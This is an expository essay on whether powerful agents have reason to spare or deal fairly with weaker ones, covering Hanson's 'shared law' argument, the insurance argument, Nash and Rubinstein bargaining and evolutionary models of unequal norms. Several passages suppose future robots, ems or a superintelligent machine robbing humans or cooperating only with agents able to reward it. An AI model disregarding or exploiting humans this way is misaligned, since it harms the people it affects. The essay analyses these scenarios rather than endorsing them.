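The economist Robin Hanson thinks a shared rule can protect the weak if the strong use it every day among themselves. In 2009 he argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values than about whether robots and people live under the same law. He suggested that someone choosing a country to retire to has few skills to offer and mainly wants the people there to respect property.

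His readers asked why the robots wouldn't kill everyone. The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he replied that almost any society could rob or kill some small group, such as its retired people, but usually doesn't. Organizing this takes a lot of effort, so the victims have to be worth robbing. Doing it once also makes it easier to do again, which gives everyone else more reason to fear being next. In an example he quoted from an essay he wrote in 1994, short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but blond people might be the victims next week.

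The stronger party here is a future majority of one's own neighbours rather than a stranger who may never appear, so p could be quite high. Political scientists give a similar explanation of why parties in power sometimes accept independent courts. But Hanson says that groups who live apart are less protected. Members of a well-connected group hear about the plan early, threaten those who proposed it, suggest other victims, and have friends who would miss them. He says slaves, ethnic minorities and neighbouring nations have more often been involved in violence. One reader objected that attempts to exterminate whole peoples were not rare in the past two centuries. Many of those victims lived among their killers, which suggests that living side by side is not enough to protect a group.

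In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends that humans and robots use the same institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the two. He has also said it is reasonable to hope that humans will be the "retirees" of a world run by ems, which are computer emulations of human brains. A critic on the economics site Econlib called this argument much weaker than it looks. One difficulty is that workers have a selfish reason to leave retired people alone, since most of them expect to retire, but an em doesn't expect to become an ordinary human. An em could therefore support a law that takes property from humans without worrying that the law would one day apply to it.

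### The agent with nobody to fear

If an agent knows that it is the strongest there will ever be, p is zero and it has no use for insurance. Defenders reply that no agent could know this. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old, so a newcomer that thinks it is the most powerful thing there is probably mistaken. Older powers may be far away or hiding. But nobody has seen any sign of them, and life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that no two such powers will ever meet.

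One sceptic tells a story about lions who are told to spare the gazelles because there may be dragons. Some of the lions believe in the dragons and hold back. The rest eat more gazelles and have more cubs, so unless a dragon comes, they end up with the savannah. The argument therefore works only if it convinces nearly every strong agent, or if those it convinces stay strong enough to stop the others.

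Immanuel Kant and Henry Sidgwick disagreed about a human version of this. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who is doing well and sees others struggling. He takes nothing from them but doesn't care to help. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone were like this. But Kant says the man can't will such a world, because he may one day need help and would have given up all hope of getting it.

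In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick answers that a strong man might weigh his chances in life and conclude that he and others like him would gain more if nobody helped anybody. Kant had seen the problem, remarking in a footnote to the *Groundwork* that many people would happily agree to do without others' kindness if it excused them from being kind.

In a 1984 article on mutual aid, Barbara Herman defends Kant by arguing that his point doesn't depend on odds. She says all human beings have some ends they can't give up and can't be sure of achieving alone, so none can reasonably give up the possibility of help, however good their prospects. On this reading, p only has to be above zero. That may be enough for human beings, who all start as infants and mostly end up frail, but it doesn't obviously apply to an agent that could meet all its needs by itself. A strong agent that declines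 the insurance also has more at stake than Kant's man, because it risks enslavement or death, while he gives up help.

When p is small, the argument can still work if mercy requires little sacrifice. Suppose a very powerful civilization could leave a weaker one alone in a small reserve by giving up 0.1 instead of 3. Even with p at 0.01, restraint is worth 0.5, which is more than the civilization gives up. But if stronger powers treat the civilization as it treated others, it can expect only a small reserve. If that saves it from 40 of the 100 it might lose, restraint is worth 0.2, which is still more than 0.1. Insurance of this kind might keep the weak alive, but it wouldn't get them a fair share.

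### Unravelling from the top

Alexander's hundred men could not agree on a ban because each knew his exact rank. The insurance argument relies on people not knowing their rank, but they often know it roughly, and that can be enough for agreement to start unravelling in the same way.

Suppose there are three tiers of powerful agents: giant, large and middling. Each agent knows its tier but not its place within it. As before, r starts at 0.5, L is 100 and G is 3. A giant puts its chance of meeting someone stronger at 2 per cent, so restraint is worth 1 to it, which is less than G, and giants exploit the weak. A large agent puts the chance at 10 per cent, which would make restraint worth 5. But half of the stronger agents it might meet are giants, who exploit everyone. Only the other half can match its restraint, so r falls to 0.25.

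| | Chance of meeting someone stronger | Share of those who exploit regardless | r | Value of restraint | Choice when G is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Giant** | 2% | none | 0.5 | 1 | exploit |
| **Large** | 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 | exploit |
| **Middling** | 50% | 40% | 0.3 | 15 | spare |

The large agents would have spared the weak if the giants had, but since the giants don't, the large agents don't either. With these numbers, the middling agents still spare the weak, because they have so much to fear from one another that restraint remains in their interest. The weak are therefore safe from agents a little stronger than themselves but have no protection from those who could do them the most harm. With other numbers, fewer groups might abandon restraint, or all of them might.

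### Rules that protect only the strong enough

A strong agent that wants insurance could support a rule that protects only agents above a certain level of power. Suppose a hundred agents rank from 1, the weakest, to 100, and the rule protects everyone from 50 up. Agent 80 does better under this rule than under one that protects everybody, because it is just as safe from agent 90 and may still exploit the 49 agents at the bottom.

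Some defenders of the insurance argument reply that no such line would stay where it was drawn. If the strong can draw it at 50, they can move it to 60 and then to 85, so even agent 80 is safe only if there is no line. This is Hanson's fear of the next round of victims. The reply has some force when the line falls at an arbitrary point on a scale, since nothing marks 50 as different from 51.

The insurance argument is weaker when everyone can see the line between those who are protected and those who aren't. People have kept and eaten hens for thousands of years, and hardly anyone worries that they will be next. The boundary between humans and other animals is a focal point, and it has stayed roughly in place with little effort to maintain it. It isn't perfectly safe, since human groups have often treated other humans like animals, but eating hens doesn't seem to have led them to do so. Powerful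 civilizations could find an equally obvious line, perhaps between beings that can reason about norms and beings that can't. They could then insure one another and still treat those below the line however they liked.

Critch's contract could be narrow in another way. He imagines beings who want protection in case they become powerless, and they could get it from a rule that covers only those who once had power. That rule would exclude a creature that had always been weak, because it never had the chance to earn protection by sparing anyone. Critch would probably say that a rule against exploiting any sentient being is simpler, and so easier for strangers to settle on. It is, but it also requires every member to give up more.

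Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, raised a more general doubt in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He argued that a superintelligent machine would not treat humans well just because it used a sophisticated decision theory, as some people had hoped. Such a theory lets agents who can predict each other cooperate, but it only helps the machine achieve the goals it already has. The machine will cooperate with agents that can offer it something and would withhold it if the machine cheated them. Humans can't make such a deal because they can't predict the machine well enough to make their own behaviour depend on what it will do.

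The insurance argument partly escapes this, because the machine's reward for sparing the weak is supposed to come from someone stronger, not from the weak themselves. But that stronger party also needs a reason to care whether the machine was kind to humans, and not just to other machines that could make deals. If it too was kind only as insurance, it could have limited its kindness to those who could make deals. The weak are safer if some of the powerful already care about them for their own sake and are strong enough that the rest have to take this into account.

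## Bargaining theory: how unequal alternatives shape the terms

A strong party that doesn't care about a weaker one, and fears nobody stronger, may still want something from it. Employers want workers, and large countries want to trade with small ones. Bargaining theory describes fairly precisely the terms they would reach. It shows that the weaker party can end up with very little even when both are rational, well informed and equally good at haggling.

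### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people who can gain by working together in more than one way. Both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's tastes. Nash gave each outcome a utility for each person, which is a number that reflects how strongly that person prefers it. He did not try to describe the conversation between them. He listed conditions that a reasonable result should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In modern terms, there are four conditions:

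- No other available deal would be better for both people.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- The result stays the same if we measure one person's utility on a different scale, for example by doubling all the numbers.
- If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still includes it.

The rule is to choose the deal that gives the largest value of

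**(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)**

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. In other words, they multiply their gains from agreeing and make the product as large as they can.

Suppose a strong party and a weak party have 100 to divide, and each values a deal only by the size of their own share. Each then gets what they would have had without a deal, plus half of what is left of the 100 after both of those amounts are subtracted.

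| Strong party without a deal | Weak party without a deal | Left to share | Strong party gets | Weak party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the second row, each party gains 15, so the product of their gains is 225. A 70/30 split would give them gains of 10 and 20, for a product of 200. In the last row there is nothing to bargain over, because the strong party can already get everything.

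Nash described such results as fair bargains, and they are even-handed in one way, since both parties gain equally from agreeing. But the weak party can still end up with 2.5 out of 100. All of the inequality comes from the disagreement point, which is what each party would have without a deal and which the rule takes as given.

For the two neighbours with one well, the disagreement point is 50 buckets for him and 10 for her. They split the remaining 40 equally. He gets 70 and pours 40 a day on his lawn, while she gets 30, which is half of what her household needs.

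The rule gives her no extra water even though a bucket for the lawn is worth only a tenth as much to him as a bucket she needs is worth to her. Above 30 buckets, valuing each one at 0.1 instead of 1 only changes the scale of his gains, and Nash's third condition makes the result independent of scale. Nash included this condition because we can work out from someone's choices how much they prefer one thing to another, but not how their satisfaction compares with somebody else's.

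In Nash's own example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, but this doesn't show that Bill gained more, because each man's utility scale is arbitrary. Nash's rule doesn't compare gains between people, which makes it easier to apply but also means that the weaker neighbour's greater need can't improve her terms.

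### Who makes the offer, and who can wait

Nash's conditions leave out how the parties negotiate, which can greatly affect the terms. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* considers a negotiation in which one side makes a single offer that the other can only accept or refuse. The proposer can then keep nearly the whole gain. With alternatives of 60 and 10, a strong proposer could offer the weak party 10.01 and keep 89.99. The weak party would do slightly better by accepting, though real people often refuse such offers. If she made the offer instead, she could keep nearly 40.

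The economist Ariel Rubinstein studied a more balanced procedure in 1982. Two people take turns making offers, and whatever they are dividing loses value to them with each round of delay. Suppose each round takes 5 per cent off the value for the strong party and 10 per cent for the weak one, perhaps because she has no savings to live on while they talk. If the strong party makes the first offer, he gets about 69 out of 100, even though neither of them would get anything without a deal. If each round took the same very small percentage off the value for both, they would split it almost evenly.

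### Choosing what to threaten

Nash's 1950 theory assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. That assumption fails in the well example, because the strong neighbour can lower the weak neighbour's water by drilling on his own land. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to cases like this. Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains by the same rule as before.

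When the parties divide 100 and care only about their shares, the strong party gets 50 plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. He therefore gains from any threat that would hurt her more than him if carried out. Suppose the strong neighbour threatens not only to drill but also to blow up the old well if they reach no deal. This would leave her with nothing and reduce his supply from 50 buckets to 46. His share of the deal rises from 70 to 73, and hers falls from 30 to 27, even though he never carries out the threat.

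She may also be able to make threats. If she could salt the groundwater, leaving him only 20 buckets and her none, and he threatened nothing beyond drilling, they would settle on 60 for him and 40 for her. That is 10 more buckets than she would get if she were harmless. Under this theory, people therefore gain from being able to do damage, and some poor people can do a good deal of it. Those who can neither help nor hurt anyone, such as Hume's powerless creatures, get the least.

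Nash assumed that threats are binding and that the parties can enforce their agreement. Without binding threats, the neighbour would have little reason to blow up the well once she had refused his terms, because he would lose 4 buckets and gain nothing. If she knows this, she can ignore the threat. The threat to drill is much more believable, since he would want to drill anyway if the talks failed.

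### The pianist and the trumpeter

In a 1954 lecture, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used Nash's work to settle a moral dispute between two bachelors in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other. They want a fair way to divide up the evenings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) represents each man's preferences as numbers, with 1 for his best outcome and 0 for his worst.

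| | Luke (piano) | Matthew (trumpet) |
|---|---|---|
| **Only Luke plays** | 1 | 2/9 |
| **Only Matthew plays** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Neither plays** | 1/6 | 0 |
| **Both play** | 0 | 1/9 |

If the talks fail, both men play. This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers the din to a silent evening. Failing to agree is less bad for Matthew, so he can press for better terms. Game theorists call this a threat advantage. Braithwaite proposed a way to put the two men's preferences on a common scale, and concluded that Luke should play on 17 of every 43 evenings and Matthew on 26.

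Other rules also favour Matthew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Nash's rule would give Luke only 1 evening in 14, or about 3 out of 43. Luke does so badly because he quite likes listening to Matthew play alone. He gains a lot from avoiding the noise even if he never plays, and Nash's rule gives little to someone who is easily satisfied. If we took the numbers in the table at face value and gave both men the same gain, Luke would get about 13 evenings. Gauthier's rule, which gives each man the same fraction of the most he could gain, would give him about 16.

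According to the encyclopedia, no bargaining rule has every property one might want. Nash's rule, for example, can leave someone worse off after new outcomes that favour them become available. Rules that avoid this problem have other drawbacks, and the rule of equal gains requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's. Choosing a rule therefore involves a moral judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics.

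Rawls discussed Luke and Matthew in a footnote to *A Theory of Justice*, where he objected that giving people shares according to their threat advantage is hardly a conception of justice. Matthew gets more evenings because he prefers noise to silence. If Luke had that preference instead, he would have the advantage, though neither man would have done anything to deserve more evenings. Rawls thought that a theory of bargaining can't tell us what is fair until we have a morally acceptable starting point, and he intended the veil of ignorance to provide one. As Otsuka (2025) recounts in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls returned to this in *Justice as Fairness*. There he also ruled out shares based on political power, wealth or natural talent, and said that fair terms must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

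People have no selfish reason to join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than they would be without it, as a defender of bargaining can point out, but that doesn't justify giving Matthew 26 evenings. If the men took alternate evenings, Matthew's payoff would average about 0.61, compared with 0.11 if they failed to agree, so he would still have good reason to accept. The disagreement point rules out some deals, and a bargaining rule then picks one of the rest, but the parties could choose a fairer one that leaves neither of them worse off than with no deal.

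When power is very unequal, there is less room to improve the weak party's terms. If two parties can divide 100, and without a deal the strong one would get 95 and the weak one nothing, the weak party can't get more than 5 unless the strong one does worse than it would with no deal. A fair division would require the strong party to accept that loss, and a theory based on mutual advantage gives it no reason to.

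### When nobody enforces the deal

Nash assumes that somebody will enforce the parties' agreement, but many people have to rely on the prospect of dealing with each other again. Suppose a strong party can gain 9 now by exploiting a weak one, but will then lose 1 in every later round because the weak party stops cooperating. The strong party's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which measures how much a gain in the next round is worth to it compared with the same gain now. δ is lower if the strong party is impatient or expects their dealings to end soon.

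His future losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). He does at least as well by keeping the agreement if:

**δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, which means δ ≥ 0.9**

If the weak party could impose a loss of 3 a round, a discount factor of 0.75 would be enough to keep the strong party from exploiting her. If she could impose a loss of only 0.1, he would need a discount factor of about 0.99. If she couldn't impose any loss, he would exploit her however much he cared about the future, because doing so wouldn't make his future any worse.

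Other people could impose the loss for her, as the able villagers do in Vanderschraaf's model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires people to be willing to punish even when they lose by it, and to be able to tell who is guilty, which gets harder as a community grows. By a result known as the folk theorem, punishment of this kind could sustain many different rules, including some that let exploiters go unpunished.

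*Social Dilemmas among Unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies how inequality affects cooperation of this kind. In its model, each player receives an endowment in every round and decides how much to put into a common pot. The contributions grow and the players share the result. Players can differ in endowment, in productivity (how much their contributions grow) and in how much they benefit from the pot. They can keep each other contributing by threatening to stop if the others do. The main theoretical result is that extreme inequality makes cooperation impossible.

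Suppose two players have endowments that add up to 100, and whatever they contribute grows by 60 per cent and is split equally between them. If both contribute everything, each gets 80.

| Endowments of the two players | Richer player gets if nobody contributes | Richer player gets if both contribute | Lowest discount factor at which the richer player keeps contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 and 50** | 50 | 80 | 0.25 |
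| **75 and 25** | 75 | 80 | 0.75 |
| **90 and 10** | 90 | 80 | none |

At 90 and 10, the richer player does better alone, so the poorer player has no effective threat.

Inequality does not always make cooperation harder. Suppose two players contribute to a pot and split it equally, and one player's contributions grow by 90 per cent while the other's grow by 30 per cent. If they start with 50 each, both will keep contributing as long as their discount factors are at least 0.37. If the more productive player starts with 75 and the other with 25, discount factors of 0.23 are enough. But if the less productive player starts with the 75, cooperation fails, because that player would get 72.5 from the pot and can keep 75 by contributing nothing.

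Hauser and colleagues also varied people's endowments and productivities in an experiment. Total earnings were highest when the more productive people had larger endowments, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive people had more. These results support the model's predictions, but the rules of the game fixed how the players shared the pot. A strong party who could also bargain over the shares might let a weaker partner contribute and still keep most of the gain.

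### Binmore's account of fairness

If people can sustain many different arrangements, they need a way to choose one. The economist Ken Binmore argued in *Natural Justice* (2005) that our sense of fairness evolved to do this. In his view, fairness works rather like a focal point, because a group that can quickly agree on what is fair avoids long and damaging fights over which arrangement to choose.

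Binmore (2007) claimed that all the fairness norms we use in daily life share a deep structure, and that Rawls's veil of ignorance is a stylized version of it. On his account, when two people wonder what would be fair, they are roughly asking what they would agree to behind such a veil. Binmore suggested that this habit grew out of food sharing among early humans. A hunter who doesn't know whether he will catch anything tomorrow has reason to agree that those who do will share with those who don't.

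To use this method, people have to compare one person's position with another's. For example, they might consider whether they would rather be a neighbour with a brown lawn or one whose household is short of water. Binmore called the preferences behind these comparisons empathetic preferences. They determine how much a gain to one person counts against a gain to another, a comparison Nash had done without. We learn these preferences from the people around us, so members of one society tend to make similar comparisons.

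Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would aim for the highest average welfare. Binmore replied that they would keep to this agreement only if someone enforced it. Otherwise, anyone who came out badly once the veil lifted would demand that positions be drawn again. He therefore expected people to settle on a division that gives each an equal gain from the agreement, as their society measures gains.

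Suppose a strong party would have 60 without an agreement and a weak party would have 10, and that by agreeing they can share a total of 100. They then have 30 to divide. If their society treats a gain of 1 for the strong party as equal to a gain of 2 for the weak one, the strong party gains 10 and the weak party gains 20, so they end up with 70 and 30. Nash's rule would have left the weak party with only 25, so the society's sense of fairness helps the weak party here.

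Binmore did not think this advantage would last. People learn how to compare positions by imitating others who do well. The strong party, who could get 75 by bargaining openly, does better if he and others come to count each unit of his gain for a little less, because he then needs a larger gain to match hers. Such comparisons spread and keep changing until nobody could do better by comparing differently. Binmore argued that the fair division is then the one the parties would have reached by bargaining without a veil, which in this example is 75 and 25. People may still sincerely call the division fair, though their idea of fairness has adjusted to the balance of power.

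On this account, fairness helps the weak mainly when something has changed and people's comparisons have not yet adjusted. It can't help those who have no power at all. If the strong party can get 100 alone, he has reason to accept only one arrangement, so a method for choosing among arrangements makes no difference.

Herbert Gintis, who used the same tools as Binmore, objected to this in *Behavioral Ethics Meets Natural Justice* (2006). He argued that people are less self-interested than Binmore assumes. Many will share with others or punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off. This matters for the weak because such people can penalize exploiters when a selfish bystander wouldn't.

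The theory is also hard to test. Binmore expected fairness to differ from bargaining power in the short run and match it in the long run. If a society treats its weak members better than their bargaining power would secure, he can say that its comparisons haven't adjusted yet. To test this, we would need to know how long the adjustment takes, which could be a few years or many generations.

Many philosophers would object that Binmore explains why people call something fair without showing that it is. The first people to condemn slavery in a slave society understood how their neighbours compared masters with slaves, but thought the comparison was wrong. Binmore accepted that his theory couldn't support that judgment, because he denied that there was any higher standard of fairness to appeal to. He could say only that they were proposing a different arrangement, which might succeed if enough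 people came to expect it.

### Coalitions of the weak

The weak can sometimes change the disagreement point by acting together. Suppose a factory with ten workers makes 1,000 a day before wages, and each worker could earn 20 elsewhere. If one worker leaves, the others cover most of the work and the factory loses only 30. A worker who bargains alone and the owner therefore have only 10 to split, and under Nash's rule the worker's wage is 25.

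If all ten threaten to leave together, the owner stands to lose the whole 1,000. The workers could earn 200 elsewhere, which leaves 800 to share. They get the 200 plus half of the 800, or 60 each. They do better because the owner's alternative is now much worse, even though they are no more productive than before and have no better jobs to go to.

The weaker neighbour could benefit in the same way. Suppose other households would refuse to trade with the strong neighbour or share their roads with him if he drilled, and this reduced the value of drilling to him from 50 buckets to 20. His alternative would then be worth 20 buckets and hers 10, so Nash's rule would give her 45 buckets instead of 30, which is still less than the 60 she needs.

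Economists have extended Nash's theory to groups in which some members could leave and make their own deal. Ray and Vohra (2024) argue that these threats limit which deals are acceptable, and shouldn't be subtracted from people's payoffs as a disagreement point is. Suppose three people have 100 to divide and would get nothing without a deal, so each can expect about 33. If two of them could get 50 by leaving together, nothing changes, because they already expect 67 between them. If they could get 80 and share it as they liked, they would reject any deal that gave them less than 80 between them. Of the remaining deals, the one with the largest product of payoffs gives them 40 each and the third person 20.

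The third person in this example might well be the weakest, since the strong can form coalitions too, as Alexander noted of his hundred men. Coalitions are also vulnerable to bribery. The factory owner could offer one worker 70 to keep working during a strike, and the strike would weaken as others took similar offers.

Workers who want to strike face much the same problem as Granovetter's rioters, and a strike may never start if they can't tell how many others would join. A shared moral judgment could help. If every household in the valley knows that the rest would call the drilling theft, each will be more willing to join a boycott. A boycott would force the strong neighbour to negotiate with the whole valley, though he may not care what they call the drilling.

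## Models of populations: which norms emerge between unequal groups

Most people who follow a custom about sharing water never bargained over it, but copied their neighbours or kept doing what had worked before. Evolutionary game theory studies how customs emerge in this way. In its models, simple agents play the same game many times and gradually shift towards whatever works best. These agents don't reason about what others would accept, so the models can show whether norms would still converge without such reasoning, and whether the weak would do well under those norms.

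### Dividing a cake

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a model of this kind in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) to explain why people so often split things equally. Two agents each demand part of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything. In a simple version, the cake is worth 10 and agents can demand 4, 5 or 6. Skyrms assumed that a demand becomes more common when agents who make it get more than the population's average, and rarer when they get less. This rule, called the replicator dynamic, can represent either natural selection or people copying those who do well.

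The population can settle into either of two stable states. In one, everyone demands 5. Anyone who demands 4 gets less than the others, and anyone who demands 6 gets nothing. In the other, two-thirds of the agents demand 4 and one-third demand 6. Both kinds get 4 on average, and an agent that demanded 5 would get only about 3.3. This state wastes cake, because two agents who each demand 4 leave some of it unclaimed, and two who each demand 6 get nothing.

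Skyrms also simulated populations dividing a cake of ten slices. Of 10,000 populations that started with random mixtures of demands, about 62 per cent ended with everyone demanding half. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains that equal division has an advantage because it is the only state in which any two agents who meet use up the cake exactly.

Equal division does even better if agents tend to meet others who make the same demand, as they might if they lived near those they had copied. Suppose a fixed share of meetings pair agents who make the same demand, and the rest are random. In the 4-5-6 game, the wasteful mixture breaks down once that share exceeds about 13 per cent, because agents who demand 5 then meet each other often enough to earn more than 4 on average, and their numbers grow.

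These agents agree on equal shares without a landmark, a shared history or any reasoning about what the others think. But they are also interchangeable, and none can tell whether a partner is strong or weak, so they cannot develop a custom of treating strong and weak partners differently.

### When agents can see groups

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, gave their agents a visible colour, fifty dark and fifty light, that had no effect on what an agent could do. Agents could demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the pie. Each agent remembered what its recent partners of each colour had demanded, and usually chose the demand that would have done best against them, but occasionally chose at random.

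In one run, it took only 225 rounds for agents of the same colour to come to split the pie equally, while dark agents took 70 and left 30 when they met light ones. In another run, the dark agents again took the larger share from the light ones and split the pie equally among themselves, but the light agents had not yet settled on how to divide it with each other.

No agent preferred one colour to the other. A few chance encounters had led light agents to expect high demands from dark ones, and an agent who expects a demand of 70 does best by asking for 30. Dark agents learned that light ones would give way, so they kept demanding 70. These demands formed a Nash equilibrium, and everyone's expectations were correct. The population had converged on this norm as fully as it could have converged on equal shares.

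Axtell and colleagues proved that equal division is the most stable outcome in the very long run, provided that random choices are rare, memories are long and the population is large enough. But a population of only ten agents without labels took more than 100,000 rounds on average to get from the quarrelsome state to equal division when each agent remembered 13 encounters. Escapes from a class system were so rare, even with ten agents of each colour, that Axtell and colleagues didn't try to time them.

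*Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner 2017) measured how often unequal norms emerge in the 4-5-6 game when agents copy successful members of their own group. With two groups of the same size, nearly 60 per cent of runs ended in an equal split between them. In the rest, one group ended up demanding 6 and the other 4, and the two groups came out ahead equally often.

Equal division is therefore about as common here as in Skyrms's single population, but the unequal outcome is worse for the losers. In Skyrms's mixture, the agents who demand 4 earn as much on average as those who demand 6, whereas between groups the losers get 4 at every meeting and the winners get 6.

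### Small groups

In Bruner's model, a group that made up 1 per cent of the population ended up with the smaller share in about 62 per cent of runs and the larger share in less than 7 per cent. Its members were no poorer or less skilled than the majority, and nobody was prejudiced against them.

This happens because the two groups learn at different speeds. Members of a tiny minority deal mostly with the majority, so they adapt to it quickly. Members of the majority seldom meet the minority, so they have little reason to adapt to it. Suppose that at the start a third of the majority asks for 4, a third for 5 and a third for 6. A minority member then earns an average of 4 by asking for 4, about 3.3 by asking for 5, and 2 by asking for 6. The minority therefore learns to ask for 4, and the majority later learns that it can get 6 from them.

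Fast learning can also help a minority if the safe demand is small enough. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, simulated agents with limited memories and varied the demands they could make. When agents could ask for 2, 5 or 8, the minority had a slight advantage, though equal division was the most common result. Asking for 2 is safe but earns so little that the minority was more likely to learn to ask for 8.

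O'Connor found that this advantage disappears under some realistic conditions. Agents who dislike risk prefer the small, safe share, and poorer people tend to dislike risk more. Suspicion of strangers also hurts minorities. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a minority of 10 per cent, the majority took the larger share in about 20 per cent of runs. The figure rose to about 85 per cent as agents became more likely to make a high demand the first time they met someone from the other group. The minority adapted to these high first demands before the majority did.

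In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022), Amadae and Watts found that majorities have the advantage when a failed bargain is very harmful, and minorities have it when a failed bargain does little harm. In Bruner's version of the game about friends who prefer different restaurants, a minority of 5 per cent got its favourite meeting place in over 64 per cent of runs.

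Bruner also tested whether a minority could protect itself by dealing mostly with its own members. This reduced the number of unequal bargains, but the unequal norm was just as likely to emerge. It helped the minority more when agents made mistakes about who belonged to which group. When the minority was 25 per cent of the population, its added disadvantage disappeared once agents misidentified more than about 5 per cent of their partners, and equal division became overwhelmingly likely.

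*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports a laboratory experiment with 112 people that supported the prediction that smaller groups do worse. But the effect depends on how people learn. Bruner found no disadvantage for the smaller group when the same proportion of each group revised its behaviour in every round, because the two groups then adapted equally fast.

### Powerful groups

Group size gives an advantage indirectly. These models usually represent power more directly, as a better disagreement point. Suppose a strong group and a weak group play the 4-5-6 game, and at some point 70 per cent of the weak group demand 4 while 30 per cent demand 5. A strong agent who demands 5 always gets it, while one who demands 6 gets it 70 per cent of the time.

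If a failed bargain leaves the strong agent with nothing, demanding 6 earns it 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on average, so it does better by demanding 5. The rest of its group will learn this too, and weak agents will then learn that they can safely demand 5 as well. But if a failed bargain still gives the strong agent 3, demanding 6 earns 4.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1, so strong agents will start to demand 6. Once more than a fifth of them do, a weak agent who gets nothing from a failed bargain does better by demanding 4, which further raises what strong agents earn by demanding 6.

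The table shows how the payoff from failure changes what a strong agent learns. In each case, the rest of the weak group demand 5.

| Strong agent's payoff if the bargain fails | Share of the weak who must demand 4 before the strong gain by demanding 6 | Share of the weak who must demand 6 before the strong gain by demanding 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 83% | 20% |
| **1** | 80% | 25% |
| **2** | 75% | 33% |
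| **3** | 67% | 50% |

Power therefore makes the strong quicker to demand more and slower to give way. In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) applied such models to collaborations between academics and found that the partner with less to lose if the collaboration fails can gain a bargaining advantage. According to O'Connor's survey, this advantage grows with the difference in power. The powerful group may still lose if early learning happens to favor the other group. But in another of O'Connor's models, the group that gained more in earlier bargains was also better placed if later ones failed, and one group always ended up with a lasting advantage.

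Waiting longer doesn't help the weak here, although it did in the model with meaningless colours. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2022) cites a proof by the economist Peyton Young that when two populations learn to bargain in this way, the most stable outcome in the long run is the Nash solution. If one side gets 3 from a failed bargain and the other gets nothing, and they can divide the 10 as finely as they like, that solution gives the first side 6.5 and the second 3.5. Agents with short memories and no grasp of bargaining theory would eventually arrive at roughly the terms that Nash's rational bargainers accept.

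LaCroix and O'Connor also asked what happens when only some members of a group are powerful. In their simulations, even one powerful member made it more likely that the whole group would get the larger share. Agents who had learned to give way to that member also gave way to others who looked the same. Powerful individuals also sometimes got less because they belonged to a group that the convention disadvantaged. LaCroix and O'Connor suggest this could help explain why women who earn as much as their husbands, or more, still tend to do more of the housework.

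Once an unequal convention exists, a weak agent can't change it alone. If all the strong demand 6, a weak agent who demands 5 gets nothing instead of 4. If a failed bargain also leaves the strong with nothing, they do better by demanding 5 once more than a sixth of the weak demand 5. If it leaves the strong with 3, more than a third of the weak have to demand 5. O'Connor concludes that moral education is unlikely to do much unless many people also change what they demand, and that reducing differences in power will help more than training people to be less biased.

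Researchers dispute how much these results tell us about real societies. *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* argues that neither the models' likeness to real situations nor the experimental evidence strongly supports them as an explanation of discrimination. It is also sceptical of the more modest claim that they show how discrimination could possibly arise, which is all Bruner claims for his own model. The models do at least show that prejudice isn't necessary for an unequal norm.

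These models are probably too optimistic in one respect. Every agent can refuse a bargain, and even the losing group gets 4 out of 10. O'Connor points out that this doesn't capture the history of colonial conquest and slavery. The philosopher Charles Mills described a "racial contract" that white people made among themselves, excluding everyone else, whereas models in which both groups make demands assume that the weak are parties to the agreement.

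### Choosing a partner or a group

In most of these models, agents have to bargain with whoever they meet. In *Evolution of Equal Division among Unequal Partners* (2015), Stéphane Debove, Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André let agents look for another partner. Strong and weak individuals divided the gains from working together, with one proposing a division and the other accepting or refusing it. Strong individuals could impose themselves on weak ones in the bargain, but a dissatisfied partner could leave. The population evolved towards equal division, even between strong and weak, across different population sizes and proportions of weak individuals.

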